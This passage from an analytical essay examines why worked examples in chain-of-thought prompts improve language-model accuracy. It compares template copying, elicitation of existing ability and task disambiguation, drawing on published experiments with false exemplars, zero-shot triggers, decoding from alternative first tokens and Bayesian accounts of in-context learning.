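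These arithmetic results don't favor template copying over elicitation or task disambiguation, which also predict that Greek letters and false sums will barely reduce performance. The results also count against strict copying, since a model that strictly copied 5 + 4 = 7 would produce a false sum too.

Studies also conflict, so it is still unclear how much harm false sums do. Text-davinci-002 scored 52.4% with the wrong equations, slightly above its 46.9% with the correct ones. But the same model had scored below standard prompting with Ye and colleagues' exemplars, which had false sums and wrong answers.

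### Where the model copied falsehoods

The sports result is better evidence of copying, because exemplars with wrong patterns lowered accuracy from 93.67% to 46.02%, far below the 71.08% the model reached with no rationales.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh point out that 46.02% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and suggest that the model may have been actively generating wrong answers. Their appendix makes this doubtful. It gives the score as 48.50% in one table and 53.7% in another, and the score ranged from 43.54% to 52.84% when the exemplars were reordered. It is safer to describe the score as about chance. Codex's score fell just as sharply, from 98.3% to 53.5%, while text-davinci-002's fell less, from 82.1% to 66.2%.

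Only the facts in the false exemplars were wrong. The exemplars kept the correct final answers and the rule that matching sports mean yes.

PaLM-62B gave wrong facts after false exemplars even when it could produce the right ones. With truthful exemplars, it wrote that Mathew Barzal plays hockey and Chris Paul plays basketball, but with false ones it wrote that Barzal plays basketball and Paul plays soccer. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh print ten outputs of this kind. In seven, the model gave the wrong sport for a player whose sport it got right with truthful exemplars. In nine, it assigned the action to American football, the sport that appears most often in the false exemplars. The ten are not a random sample, because the model got all of these questions wrong with the ordinary prompt. They illustrate the copying but don't show how common it was.

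The simple elicitation view does not predict this result. The model had the knowledge, and the exemplars did get it to write out steps, so those steps should have stayed true. Task disambiguation can better explain the result. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh themselves suggest that the false facts may have confused the model about the task. If every exemplar puts someone in the wrong sport, perhaps the task is to assign sports arbitrarily and compare them. A model doing that would score about 50%.

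Another of their experiments makes this reply less convincing. When they replaced the name of the sport in the exemplars with the word "SPORT", accuracy dropped to 64.59%. Asked about the basketball player Norman Powell committing a blocking foul, the model wrote that Powell is a "SPORT1" player, that the foul is part of "SPORT2", and that the answer is therefore no. These steps fit no obvious intended task and look like text copied from the prompt.

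Placeholders for the action (92.11% accuracy) or the player (85.9%) did much less harm. The question includes both the player and the action, so the model can fill those slots from there, but it has to recall the sport. This may also explain why false sums did little damage in arithmetic. The question supplies the numbers, and the result of an easy sum follows from them, whereas a sentence about Chris Paul contains nothing to correct the claim that he plays soccer.

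Even truthful exemplars can cause copying. In a third task, the exemplars showed lists of digits unsorted and then sorted, without any instruction to sort. When every sorted list in the prompt began with 1, PaLM-62B solved 80% of the problems whose answers began with 1 and none of those whose answers began with 2. When every sorted list began with 2, it solved none of the first kind and 68.89% of the second. Mixing the two kinds of exemplars raised the scores to 91.1% and 84.4%.

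The model had picked up an incidental feature that all the exemplars shared, and exemplars whose answers are always option A exploit a similar tendency. But disambiguation explains the sorting result equally well. Without an instruction, the task could reasonably be read as "write the digits in order, starting from 1", and the mixed exemplars rule out that reading. Telling the model to sort would have helped to separate the two explanations.

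### How close the match has to be

If models copy their worked examples, the examples should help most on problems that closely resemble them. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from planning problems, in which the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as arranging objects on a table into a stack. It reports that chain-of-thought prompting works only when the model can do "straightforward pattern matching between the example and the problem."

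A model that had learned a general procedure for building stacks from one worked example should be able to build different stacks. The study found no such general learning, and also cast doubt on whether it occurs in more standard tasks, including joining last letters, tracking coin flips and multi-step arithmetic. Its planning transcripts come from GPT-4, so they are evidence about an older generation of models.

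The word "only" is also too strong if it means that problems must have the same form as the exemplars. Wei and colleagues' two-word exemplars helped PaLM 540B join the last letters of longer names too, though they helped less as the names got longer. If "pattern matching" covers every case in which a model extends a procedure correctly, it no longer differs from applying a rule. Describing this result as matching a longer pattern therefore does not rule out that the model applied a rule.

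*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes a related failure on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing chain-of-thought examples, major models wrote responses in the same style but often did not reach a correct solution.

Copying could cause this when an exemplar shows only the successful path, because it then contains no backtracking to imitate. A written solution for making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 might be 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The solution is three lines long, but finding it requires a search. There are up to 48 possible first moves (four operations on twelve ordered pairs), and many can't lead to 24. For example, someone who starts with 7 + 8 = 15 can't get to 24 from 15, 8 and 4, and has to go back.

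Still, this is weak evidence for copying. A model that couldn't do the search would fail whether or not it was copying, and its failed attempts would follow the style of the exemplars. Copying and inability to search would be easier to separate in models that check and revise their work as they write.

### Exemplars that hurt models trained to reason

Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding correct final answers. These models write long rationales in which they try ideas and correct themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars do little for strong models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found that exemplars can make reasoning models perform worse.

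DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was reportedly concerned that standard exemplars might hurt its reasoning models and evaluated the models without any. OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models, although this advice may be as much about instructions to think step by step as about exemplars.

One possible explanation is that the usual exemplars are worse than what these models write on their own. To test this, Wang, Liang and colleagues used rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and chose the exemplars most similar to each test question. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's rationales. The benchmarks were AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

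Worked examples lowered every model's accuracy on both AIME and GPQA. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the drop was 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

Wang, Liang and colleagues identify two failure modes. In "semantic misleading", the model treats the new question as the same problem as the exemplar and copies the exemplar's steps. In "strategy transfer failure", the exemplar contains a useful method, but the model doesn't extract it or apply it properly.

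Wang, Liang and colleagues' main example of the first failure is a problem about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The exemplar used the same digits to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and split the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The model then wrote that in the new problem, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18. The researchers treat this step as mistakenly copied from the exemplar.

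The model may have taken 18 from the exemplar without justifying it, but 18 is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once. Divisibility by 22 requires divisibility by 11, so the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions must differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference is even. It is also at most 16, because the four largest digits sum to 26 and the four smallest to 10. The difference must therefore be 0, which makes both sums 18. The model then only had to make the last digit even.

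The model makes a clearer error on a problem about chairs. In a row of 16 chairs, no occupied chair may have occupied chairs on both sides, so two adjacent chairs may be occupied but three may not. The exemplar had forbidden adjacent pairs, and the model forbade them too. Wang, Liang and colleagues classify this as a failure to transfer a strategy, because the model didn't use the exemplar's helpful method of listing neighbors. It also looks a lot like copying, since the model used the exemplar's rule instead of the question's.

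In a physics example, by contrast, copying the exemplar's steps would have given the right answer. The task was to find how far a fast particle travels before it decays. The exemplar calculated the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it to account for time dilation, and then calculated the distance. The new question needed the same steps, but the model skipped the second and got a distance that was too short. Failures like this are evidence against template copying.

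Wang, Liang and colleagues give individual examples of the two failures but do not report how often each occurred. The length of the exemplars may also have contributed to the loss. The rationales in the AIME exemplars averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the longest had nearly 14,000. The researchers warn that such long contexts may confuse a model. A comparison with equally long but unrelated text would have shown how much of the loss was due to similarity.

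One of their fixes suggests that copying played a part. They kept the exemplar in the prompt while the model wrote its rationale, then removed the exemplar before the model gave its final answer. This worked better than ordinary one-exemplar prompting but worse than using no exemplars.

The full remedy, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the exemplar's question with the new one, note which of the exemplar's strategies might apply, and then write a new rationale without seeing the exemplar's. An extended version adds rounds of self-correction. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.00% with no exemplars, 48.00% with the basic method, and 51.33% with the extended one.

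Some of that gain probably comes from extra computation. Without exemplars, asking the same model each question three times and taking the most common answer gave 46.66%, and asking 32 times gave 52.00%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points. Insight-to-Solve seems to stop exemplars from doing harm, but it is less clear that the exemplars add much.

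### Copying the form and supplying the content

Text-davinci-002 wrote valid steps after being shown the invalid version of Leah's problem. This is the main objection to the view that models copy the template, because a model that only copied could not produce valid steps from invalid examples.

Some of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's own results raise the same difficulty. One question is how many legs there are in a pet store with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. Prompted with ordinary exemplars that never mention legs, PaLM-62B wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, and it got the correct total of 48.

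A defender of the copying view can reply that the model copies the form of a rationale and gets the content from training. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude something close to this, that the words in a rationale help the model draw on common knowledge. One model output in their study shows both the copying and the use of knowledge from training. The exemplars had rationales about different people and objects from their questions. The question was about Andrea, who had $36, spent $11 on a sweater, gave her brother $4 and saved the rest. The model wrote about 36 apples in a basket, subtracted 11 and then 4, and correctly answered 21. It copied the mismatch between question and rationale but chose the right operations for the actual question. The irrelevant rationales that text-davinci-002 wrote after irrelevant exemplars are a less successful example of the same behavior.

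The reply works for this case, but the distinction between form and content fails in some others. Chris Paul's sport and the first digit of a sorted list are both content, and the model took both from its exemplars. It is more accurate to say that models tend to copy whatever their exemplars have in common, unless the question or their training supplies a strong alternative. A sum such as 32 + 42 has one familiar answer, so a false example has little effect on it, while a hockey player's sport is apparently easier to override.

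This version of the view must also allow for limits on what models learn in training. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh took 25 arithmetic questions that PaLM-62B had answered correctly and replaced the small numbers with much larger ones. Accuracy fell to 12%. Some decline was likely because they had chosen only questions the model got right. But using a calculator to evaluate the outputs raised accuracy only to 30%, so most of the failures were not just bad arithmetic. The model often got the steps wrong when the numbers were unfamiliar.

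Even after these concessions, template copying explains why rationales keep the layout and phrasing of the exemplars, sometimes along with their false facts. It also explains part of the gain, because copying the layout puts intermediate results before the answer. But to explain why those results are correct, defenders of this view have to rely on an ability the model had before it saw the prompt.

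## The view that examples elicit an ability already present

The elicitation account takes the prior ability that template copying has to assume and makes it the main explanation of the gain.

### What the claim says

The account combines two claims. The model could already solve the problem in writing before it saw any exemplar, and exemplars make it more likely to do so. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which the model writes out steps, $s$ its accuracy when it writes them, and $d$ its accuracy when it answers at once. Its overall accuracy is then

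$$A = r\,s + (1 - r)\,d$$

Examples raise $r$ and leave $s$ unchanged if they elicit an ability the model already has, but they raise $s$ if they teach the model how to solve the problem.

A score measured only with worked examples in the prompt can't show whether the examples elicited an ability or taught it. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems after seeing eight worked examples. It may already have been able to solve that many by writing out its steps, or it may have learned the whole method from the prompt. To test the elicitation claim, researchers have to get the model to write out steps without examples and measure how often it is right.

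### Splitting a gain into triggering and teaching

A rough way to separate the effects is to compare accuracy with no exemplars ($A_0$), with invalid exemplars and with valid ones. Invalid exemplars show the model that it should write steps, but they don't show it the right steps. So

$$\text{triggering} = A_{\text{invalid}} - A_0 \qquad \text{teaching} = A_{\text{valid}} - A_{\text{invalid}}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scores are 20%, 50% and 60%. Triggering is then worth 30 points and teaching 10.

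This split assumes that invalid exemplars neither mislead the model nor teach it anything useful. If the bad steps lower its score by 5 points, triggering was worth 35 points and teaching only 5. The second assumption is doubtful, because even Leah's invalid rationale shows how to lay out a solution. If the layout is worth 10 points and counts as teaching, triggering and teaching are worth 20 points each.

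The prompt without exemplars must not contain another trigger, such as an instruction to show the working, because that would raise $A_0$ and hide part of the triggering effect. The scoring must also treat all prompts alike. If a script rejects correct answers to 10% of the questions when there are no exemplars, the true baseline is 30%, and triggering adds only 20 points.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that text-davinci-002 scored 10.4% on GSM8K when the prompt contained only the question. Wang and colleagues found that the same model scored 39.5% with invalid exemplars and 48.5% with valid ones. Triggering therefore accounts for 29.1 points of the gain and teaching for 9.0, or 76% and 24%. Combining two studies is risky, but these two agree closely where they overlap. Kojima and colleagues got 15.6% with standard prompting and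 48.7% with valid rationales, each within 0.2 points of Wang and colleagues' score.

They also found a trigger that contains no worked example. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question, then using a second prompt to extract the answer, raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. That is almost the same as the score with invalid exemplars, although the added sentence has no arithmetic or layout for the model to copy. PaLM 540B, which had no instruction training, improved from 12.5% to 43.0%.

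The wording mattered only insofar as it led the model to write out steps. On MultiArith, a benchmark of easier arithmetic problems, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with the question alone, 78.7% with the original sentence, 77.3% with the word "First" and a comma, and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

Another of their experiments is harder for the elicitation account to explain. They gave the model exemplars with common-sense rationales and multiple-choice answers, then asked it arithmetic questions. If any worked example could trigger step-by-step work, these should have helped about as much as the instruction. On AQUA-RAT, which also has multiple-choice answers, the model scored 31.9% with the exemplars and 33.5% with the instruction. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it scored only 27.0% with the exemplars, compared with 78.7% with the instruction. The model evidently also picks up from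 an exemplar what kind of answer to give, and an exemplar with the wrong kind can cancel most of the benefit.

### Solutions behind a less likely first word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, also removed the instruction to think step by step, which still prompts a model to write out steps. They gave PaLM-2 Large, a Google model with no training beyond pretraining, only the question and a label marking where the answer should start.

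Under greedy decoding, the model usually answered immediately. Wang and Zhou instead started the output with each of the ten most probable first tokens and used greedy decoding from there. This produced ten outputs per question, some of which contained worked solutions.

In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. The model's most probable output was $60, which is wrong. Several less probable openings also led straight to 60. The tenth opening led to a worked solution. The model multiplied 16 by 5 to get 80, subtracted 16, which is 40% of the price of eight glasses, and reached the correct answer of $64.

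To be useful, the method needs a way to pick the right output without knowing the answer. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its final answer. For each token of the answer, they took the probability of the most likely token, $p^1_t$, minus that of the runner-up, $p^2_t$, and averaged the differences over the $n$ tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(p^1_t - p^2_t\right)$$

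On the question about Kylar's glasses, confidence was 0.994 for the worked solution and 0.029 for the most probable output. For 88% of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the output with the highest confidence contained written steps.

Choosing the most confident output raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. An instruction-tuned version of the model scored 67.8%, so this method closed most of the gap without any further training.

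The gain depended on changing the first token, not just on making ten attempts. When Wang and Zhou sampled ten outputs in the ordinary way and took the most common answer, accuracy reached only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer.

This is the most direct evidence for elicitation, because it shows a low $r$ alongside a much higher $s$. PaLM-2 Large could solve many problems by writing out its reasoning, but it seldom started to do so. The researchers suggest that this is because most questions in its training text were easy enough to answer immediately. On this view, a worked example helps by making an opening such as "We can calculate" more probable.

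### Recent models without exemplars

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues tested more recent instruction-tuned models from several families, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and LLaMA3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and found that exemplars add little for the stronger models. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so exemplars weren't needed to trigger reasoning. Any further gain from them had to come from what they taught the model, or from something incidental such as the format of the answer.

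The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the Qwen models. The last column corrects the script's misreading of boxed answers on GSM8K.

| Model and benchmark | Eight exemplars | No exemplars | No exemplars, scoring corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 95.75% | 91.58% | 95.83% |
| Base, GSM8K | 90.52% | 84.69% | 90.27% |
| Instruction-tuned, MATH | 81.30% | 81.64% | – |
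| Base, MATH | 75.82% | 70.60% | – |

On GSM8K, worked examples seemed to raise the instruction-tuned model's score by 4.17 points. Correcting the script raised the model's score without examples by 4.25 points, so format accounts for the entire apparent benefit. For the base model, format accounts for 5.58 of the 5.83 points, or 96%.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues kept the original scoring and replaced more and more of each exemplar with "xxx". Accuracy dropped, but the exemplars still helped when only "So the answer is" remained. When they removed that phrase too, accuracy fell to about the level without exemplars.

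A score near 96% leaves little room for improvement, so GSM8K alone is a weak test. MATH is more informative because the instruction-tuned model failed almost a fifth of the problems. Exemplars didn't help that model on MATH either, but they raised the base model's score by 5.2 points.

To test whether the exemplars were badly chosen or too simple, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting them, including picking the most complex rationales and the ones most similar to the question. The few improvements over prompting without exemplars were small, around 0.2 points in the cases they describe. They also used solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, as exemplars. These worked better than ordinary exemplars and occasionally better than none, as with Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, but the advantage was not consistent.

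They define a strong model as one that scores higher without exemplars than with them, so their conclusion that exemplars don't help strong models is true by definition. The informative result is which models count as strong. With corrected scoring, even the small Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-3B did best without exemplars, while LLaMA3.2-1B and the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B improved with them.

Cheng and colleagues think that exemplars supply the weaker models with steps they can't produce themselves, which would be teaching. But a weak model might already be able to produce the steps and need an exemplar only because it fails to follow the instruction. Testing those models with invalid exemplars would help show which explanation is right.

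### Whether strong models ignore the exemplars

To find out why exemplars had so little effect, Cheng and colleagues damaged them. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In one exemplar, Kalinda and her mother do a 360-piece puzzle at 4 and 2 pieces a minute, and DeepSeek-R1's solution calculates that they need an hour. Shuffling turned this exemplar into a long, disordered list of words such as "pieces", "minute" and "hour". In most settings, the damage barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The content of the exemplars had similarly made little difference to Flan-PaLM, whereas text-davinci-002 had lost most of its gain from exemplars when their words were out of order.

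Cheng and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For a randomly chosen GSM8K question, Qwen2.5-7B gave low attention weights to the worked examples and higher ones to the instruction and the question. They conclude that the model largely ignored the examples.

The attention evidence is weak. Exemplars contain many tokens, so small weights can add up. Instruction and question tokens can also pick up information from the exemplars in early layers, so later layers could use that information without attending to the exemplars directly.

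Some of the paper's other results show that "ignore" is too strong. LLaMA3.1-8B had nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without exemplars, but it got 92 questions wrong only without them and 91 wrong only with them. It got another 91 wrong in both settings. Exemplars therefore changed which problems the model solved, though any small change to a prompt might do that.

Outside mathematics, exemplars sharply lowered accuracy. On logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.65% without exemplars and 41.55% with them. On CommonsenseQA, the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 79.85% to 25.14%. Cheng and colleagues found that the models had started to repeat themselves or write illogical text. Drops this large could not have occurred if the models were ignoring their exemplars. The results fit better with the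 view that exemplars affect the models but have nothing to teach them about school mathematics.

In a broader survey, *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and likewise found that prompts with worked examples performed about as well as an instruction to reason in steps. The 1,218 comparisons they collected from 110 earlier papers suggest that the ability being elicited is mainly symbolic, mathematical and logical reasoning. Writing steps improved results by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the averages were 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

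On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output. Sprague and colleagues separated setting up a problem from working it out, and found that written steps mainly helped with the working out. So the ability that examples trigger is better described as calculating in writing than as reasoning in general.

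### How training text could produce the ability

The experiments so far don't explain how a model could acquire an ability that it doesn't show when it answers immediately. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to how training text is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related things. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but may not mention its climate, which the page on Paris describes. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can connect the two facts more easily if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

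The smallest version of this has three yes-or-no variables, where A affects C only through B. Training text shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The model can still work out how likely C is, given A, by going through B:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. If A is true, the probability of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that answers directly has no data on A and C together, so if C is true 45% of the time overall, the model will tend to answer 0.45 whether or not A is true.

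Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of variables under a simplified training objective. The best possible model learns a blend of the true probability and a uniform guess for variables that appeared together in training, but only the uniform guess for variables that never did. Reasoning through the intermediate variables preserves some of the true relationship, so the estimate is less biased than a direct answer.

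The researchers then trained small language models from scratch on artificial networks of 100 variables. Each training sample listed values, such as "X42=1", for variables in one neighbourhood of the network. In each of ten networks, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a sample. The researchers gave a model one variable from such a pair and had it predict the other, either immediately or after writing values for other variables it selected.

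Predictions were significantly more accurate when the model first wrote the values of other variables. Irrelevant values did not help, so the benefit didn't come from extra text. The advantage nearly vanished when each training sample covered almost the whole network. Direct prediction was already close to perfect for related variables that the model had often seen together in local samples.

No exemplars were involved, so the step-by-step ability here came entirely from training. This result explains a high $s$ better than it explains how exemplars affect $r$. The training samples were themselves lists of values leading up to a target, so the models had already learned to write intermediate results. Prystawski and colleagues also say their findings apply less to prompts with worked examples.

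### Tasks with little or nothing to elicit

If exemplars only trigger an existing ability, they should fail on a task for which training did not provide that ability. The artificial networks allow a related test without exemplars, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. In one control, they grouped the variables according to the wrong network, so variables that appeared together usually had little influence on each other. The models did not reliably learn the individual relationships, so writing intermediate values did not help, as the elicitation account predicts.

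A test this clean is difficult with large commercial models because, as Kojima and colleagues note, details of their training data are not public. The closest evidence comes from artificial puzzles that probably resemble little in the training text. Wang and Zhou searched PaLM-2 Large's ten openings for worked solutions to such puzzles, again without giving the model worked examples.

| Task | Greedy decoding | Most confident of ten outputs |
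|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin, 2 possible flips | 70% | 94% |
| Tracking a coin, 3 possible flips | 53% | 57% |
| Tracking a coin, 4 possible flips | 48% | 55% |
| Judging who is lying, 3 statements | 76% | 87% |
| Judging who is lying, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic, easiest version | 39% | 56% |
| Multi-step arithmetic, hardest version | 0% | 16% |

The model could find correct solutions with one or two steps but struggled with three or more. It often lost track of the coin, and in arithmetic it tended to calculate from left to right instead of in the correct order. Wang and Zhou say exemplars have a larger "teaching" role in these tasks. For instance, exemplars for the puzzle about liars lead the model to write down after each statement who is telling the truth, and in most cases it simply follows that pattern. This is close to what the template-copying view predicts.

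But failing to find an ability with one method doesn't prove that it is missing. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 scored 91.4% on coin problems with four possible flips when given only the instruction to think step by step. That is a different model, with instruction training, so PaLM-2 Large may have lacked the ability, or it may have had solutions that began with a token outside its top ten. Every measurement without exemplars gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. This makes the elicitation account hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that nobody has found the right trigger.

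Base-9 addition is still a problem for this view. If the most misleading exemplars in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are counted as the invalid ones, triggering accounts for −1.2 points of GPT-3.5's gain and teaching for 40.4. Teaching probably contributed less than that, because the calculation assumes that bad exemplars do no harm, and the misleading steps did. Even so, the result is almost the reverse of the one for school arithmetic, where triggering accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

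### Whether the ability is only memory

A sceptic could argue that exemplars or an instruction only prompt the model to reproduce solutions memorised during training, rather than eliciting an ability to solve problems. GSM8K and similar benchmarks are public, so the training data may have included their problems and solutions.

Memorised answers alone can't explain the results. A model that had memorised the answers could give them immediately, but text-davinci-002 solved about four times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote steps first. Memorised solutions are harder to rule out, because a model might be able to reach a memorised answer only by writing out the text that came before it.

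Kojima and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely because the same instruction improved several large models on many kinds of task. This is weak support, since a large model's training data could include solutions to many kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so much worked reasoning that they have learned the skill. This is also a form of memory, but a model can apply a remembered method to problems that were not in its training data.

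Questions that few people have written about are a better test. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large whether each of 100 celebrities was born in an even or odd year. It got 57% right with greedy decoding, little better than guessing, and 95% when they chose its most confident output. For Nicolas Cage, the worked outputs first gave his birth year, 1964, and then called it even. The birth years had to come from the training data, but that data is unlikely to have included a solution to the same question for every celebrity. The experiments with artificial networks rule out memorised solutions, because the models had learned the links between neighbouring variables, but the variables in each test pair never appeared in the same training sample.

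## The view that examples settle which task is meant

The elicitation account treats an exemplar as a trigger for an ability, while the task-disambiguation account treats it as evidence about what the user wants. The latter would explain why Kojima and colleagues' multiple-choice exemplars, which indicated the wrong kind of answer, helped so little with arithmetic.

### How a prompt shifts probability among tasks

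Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed the best-known version of this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the consistent structure of ordinary documents. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is reading, even though nothing in the training data labels it. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept, but this section calls it a task.

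The same inference can happen with a prompt. In their example, the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" are followed by "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last line could also continue with an occupation. After the first two lines, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

The first factor in the decomposition given earlier was the probability of each task given the prompt. Xie and colleagues get it from Bayes' rule:

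$$p(t \mid E, q) = \frac{p(t)\; p(E, q \mid t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t')\; p(E, q \mid t')}$$

As before, $t$ is a task, $E$ the exemplars and $q$ the new question. The prior, $p(t)$, is how common the task is in the training text. The likelihood, $p(E, q \mid t)$, is the probability that text written for that task would contain these exemplars and this question. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every possible task $t'$, so that the probabilities of all the tasks sum to 1.

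When we compare two tasks, the denominator cancels. If the exemplars are also independent of one another once the task is known, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor:

$$\frac{p(t_1 \mid E, q)}{p(t_2 \mid E, q)} = \frac{p(t_1)}{p(t_2)} \times \frac{p(q \mid t_1)}{p(q \mid t_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(e_i \mid t_1)}{p(e_i \mid t_2)}$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ exemplars.

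Real prompts don't quite fit this formula, because natural text rarely strings unrelated exemplars together. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the right task still becomes the most probable as the number of exemplars grows, as long as each exemplar adds more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between exemplars remove. If some tasks are too similar to meet this condition, the expected error still falls as the exemplars get longer. A rationale makes an exemplar much longer, so on this account it should also make the task clearer.

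They then trained small networks on an artificial dataset of documents with hidden tasks. The networks learned to use exemplars, although nothing in their training was designed to teach this, and they did better with more and longer exemplars. The hidden tasks in the training data were crucial to this ability. Larger networks also used exemplars better than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. The theory does not account for this result, because it covers only the training text and assumes that the model has learned its distribution exactly.

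### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a prompt could call for either of two tasks, "solve in steps", with a prior of 0.2, or "answer at once", with 0.8. The odds on "solve in steps" start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that the new question fits both tasks equally well.

A valid exemplar is, say, five times as likely under "solve in steps". An invalid one is four times as likely, since it still sets out steps on the right subject before giving an answer. An irrelevant one is half as likely, because its rationale is unrelated to its question. The results after four exemplars are as follows.

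| Exemplars | Factor for each | Odds after four | Probability of "solve in steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5 | 0.25 × 5⁴ = 156.25 | 0.994 |
| Invalid | 4 | 0.25 × 4⁴ = 64 | 0.985 |
| Irrelevant | 1/2 | 0.25 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.016 | 0.015 |

Valid and invalid exemplars have almost the same effect because both raise the probability of the intended task close to 1. Irrelevant exemplars lower it. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in text-davinci-002, which kept most of its gain with invalid exemplars and lost all of it with fully irrelevant ones.

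The numbers were invented to fit the pattern, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They also imply too small a loss. Suppose the model scores 48.5% when it solves in steps and 15.4% when it answers at once, which were its scores with valid rationales and with standard prompting. Lowering the probability of "solve in steps" from 0.994 to 0.985 would then reduce its score by only 0.3 points. The actual loss was 9 points, so a choice between these two tasks can't fully explain it.

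### When bad exemplars should win

The missing loss might come from a third task, "write invalid reasoning". People seldom do this on purpose, so suppose its prior odds relative to "solve in steps" are one to a million. But this task would produce invalid exemplars, so suppose each one favours it by 20 to 1.

After four invalid exemplars, its odds are 20⁴ / 1,000,000 = 0.16, so "solve in steps" is still much more likely. A fifth exemplar raises the odds to 3.2, and after eight they are 25,600. The model would seem unaffected by the bad reasoning at first, then switch to imitating it within two or three more exemplars.

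With these numbers, text-davinci-002 should have switched tasks, because Wang and colleagues' prompt contained eight invalid exemplars, but it kept writing valid steps. If the prior odds are one in a million, eight exemplars that each multiply the odds by 5.6 would make the two tasks equally likely. So either the true factor is smaller than 5.6, or the prior odds are much longer than one in a million.

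A small factor is plausible, because those eight exemplars did not share a wrong procedure. "Write invalid reasoning" covers a great many wrong solutions, so each one has little probability under that task. Exemplars that all fit a narrower task, such as "add what people eat instead of subtracting it", would raise that task's probability far more. The account therefore predicts that models will copy a consistent mistake more readily than a mixture of mistakes. This fits the finding that PaLM-62B copied Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's false sports exemplars.

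This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers who don't measure the priors and factors independently can choose values that fit almost any result after the fact.

### Random labels and new labels

Classification tasks make it simpler to test exemplars that conflict with a model's training, because researchers only have to change the one-word label in each exemplar. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. An exemplar that labels a glowing film review negative still shows that the task is to judge sentiment. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to lay out the answer.

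Most of those experiments used 16 exemplars and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, went up to 32 exemplars and 175 billion parameters, using models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 datasets. They compared three kinds of label:

- **Correct labels** allow both task recognition and task learning.
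- **Random labels** allow only task recognition, since there is no true link between input and label to learn.
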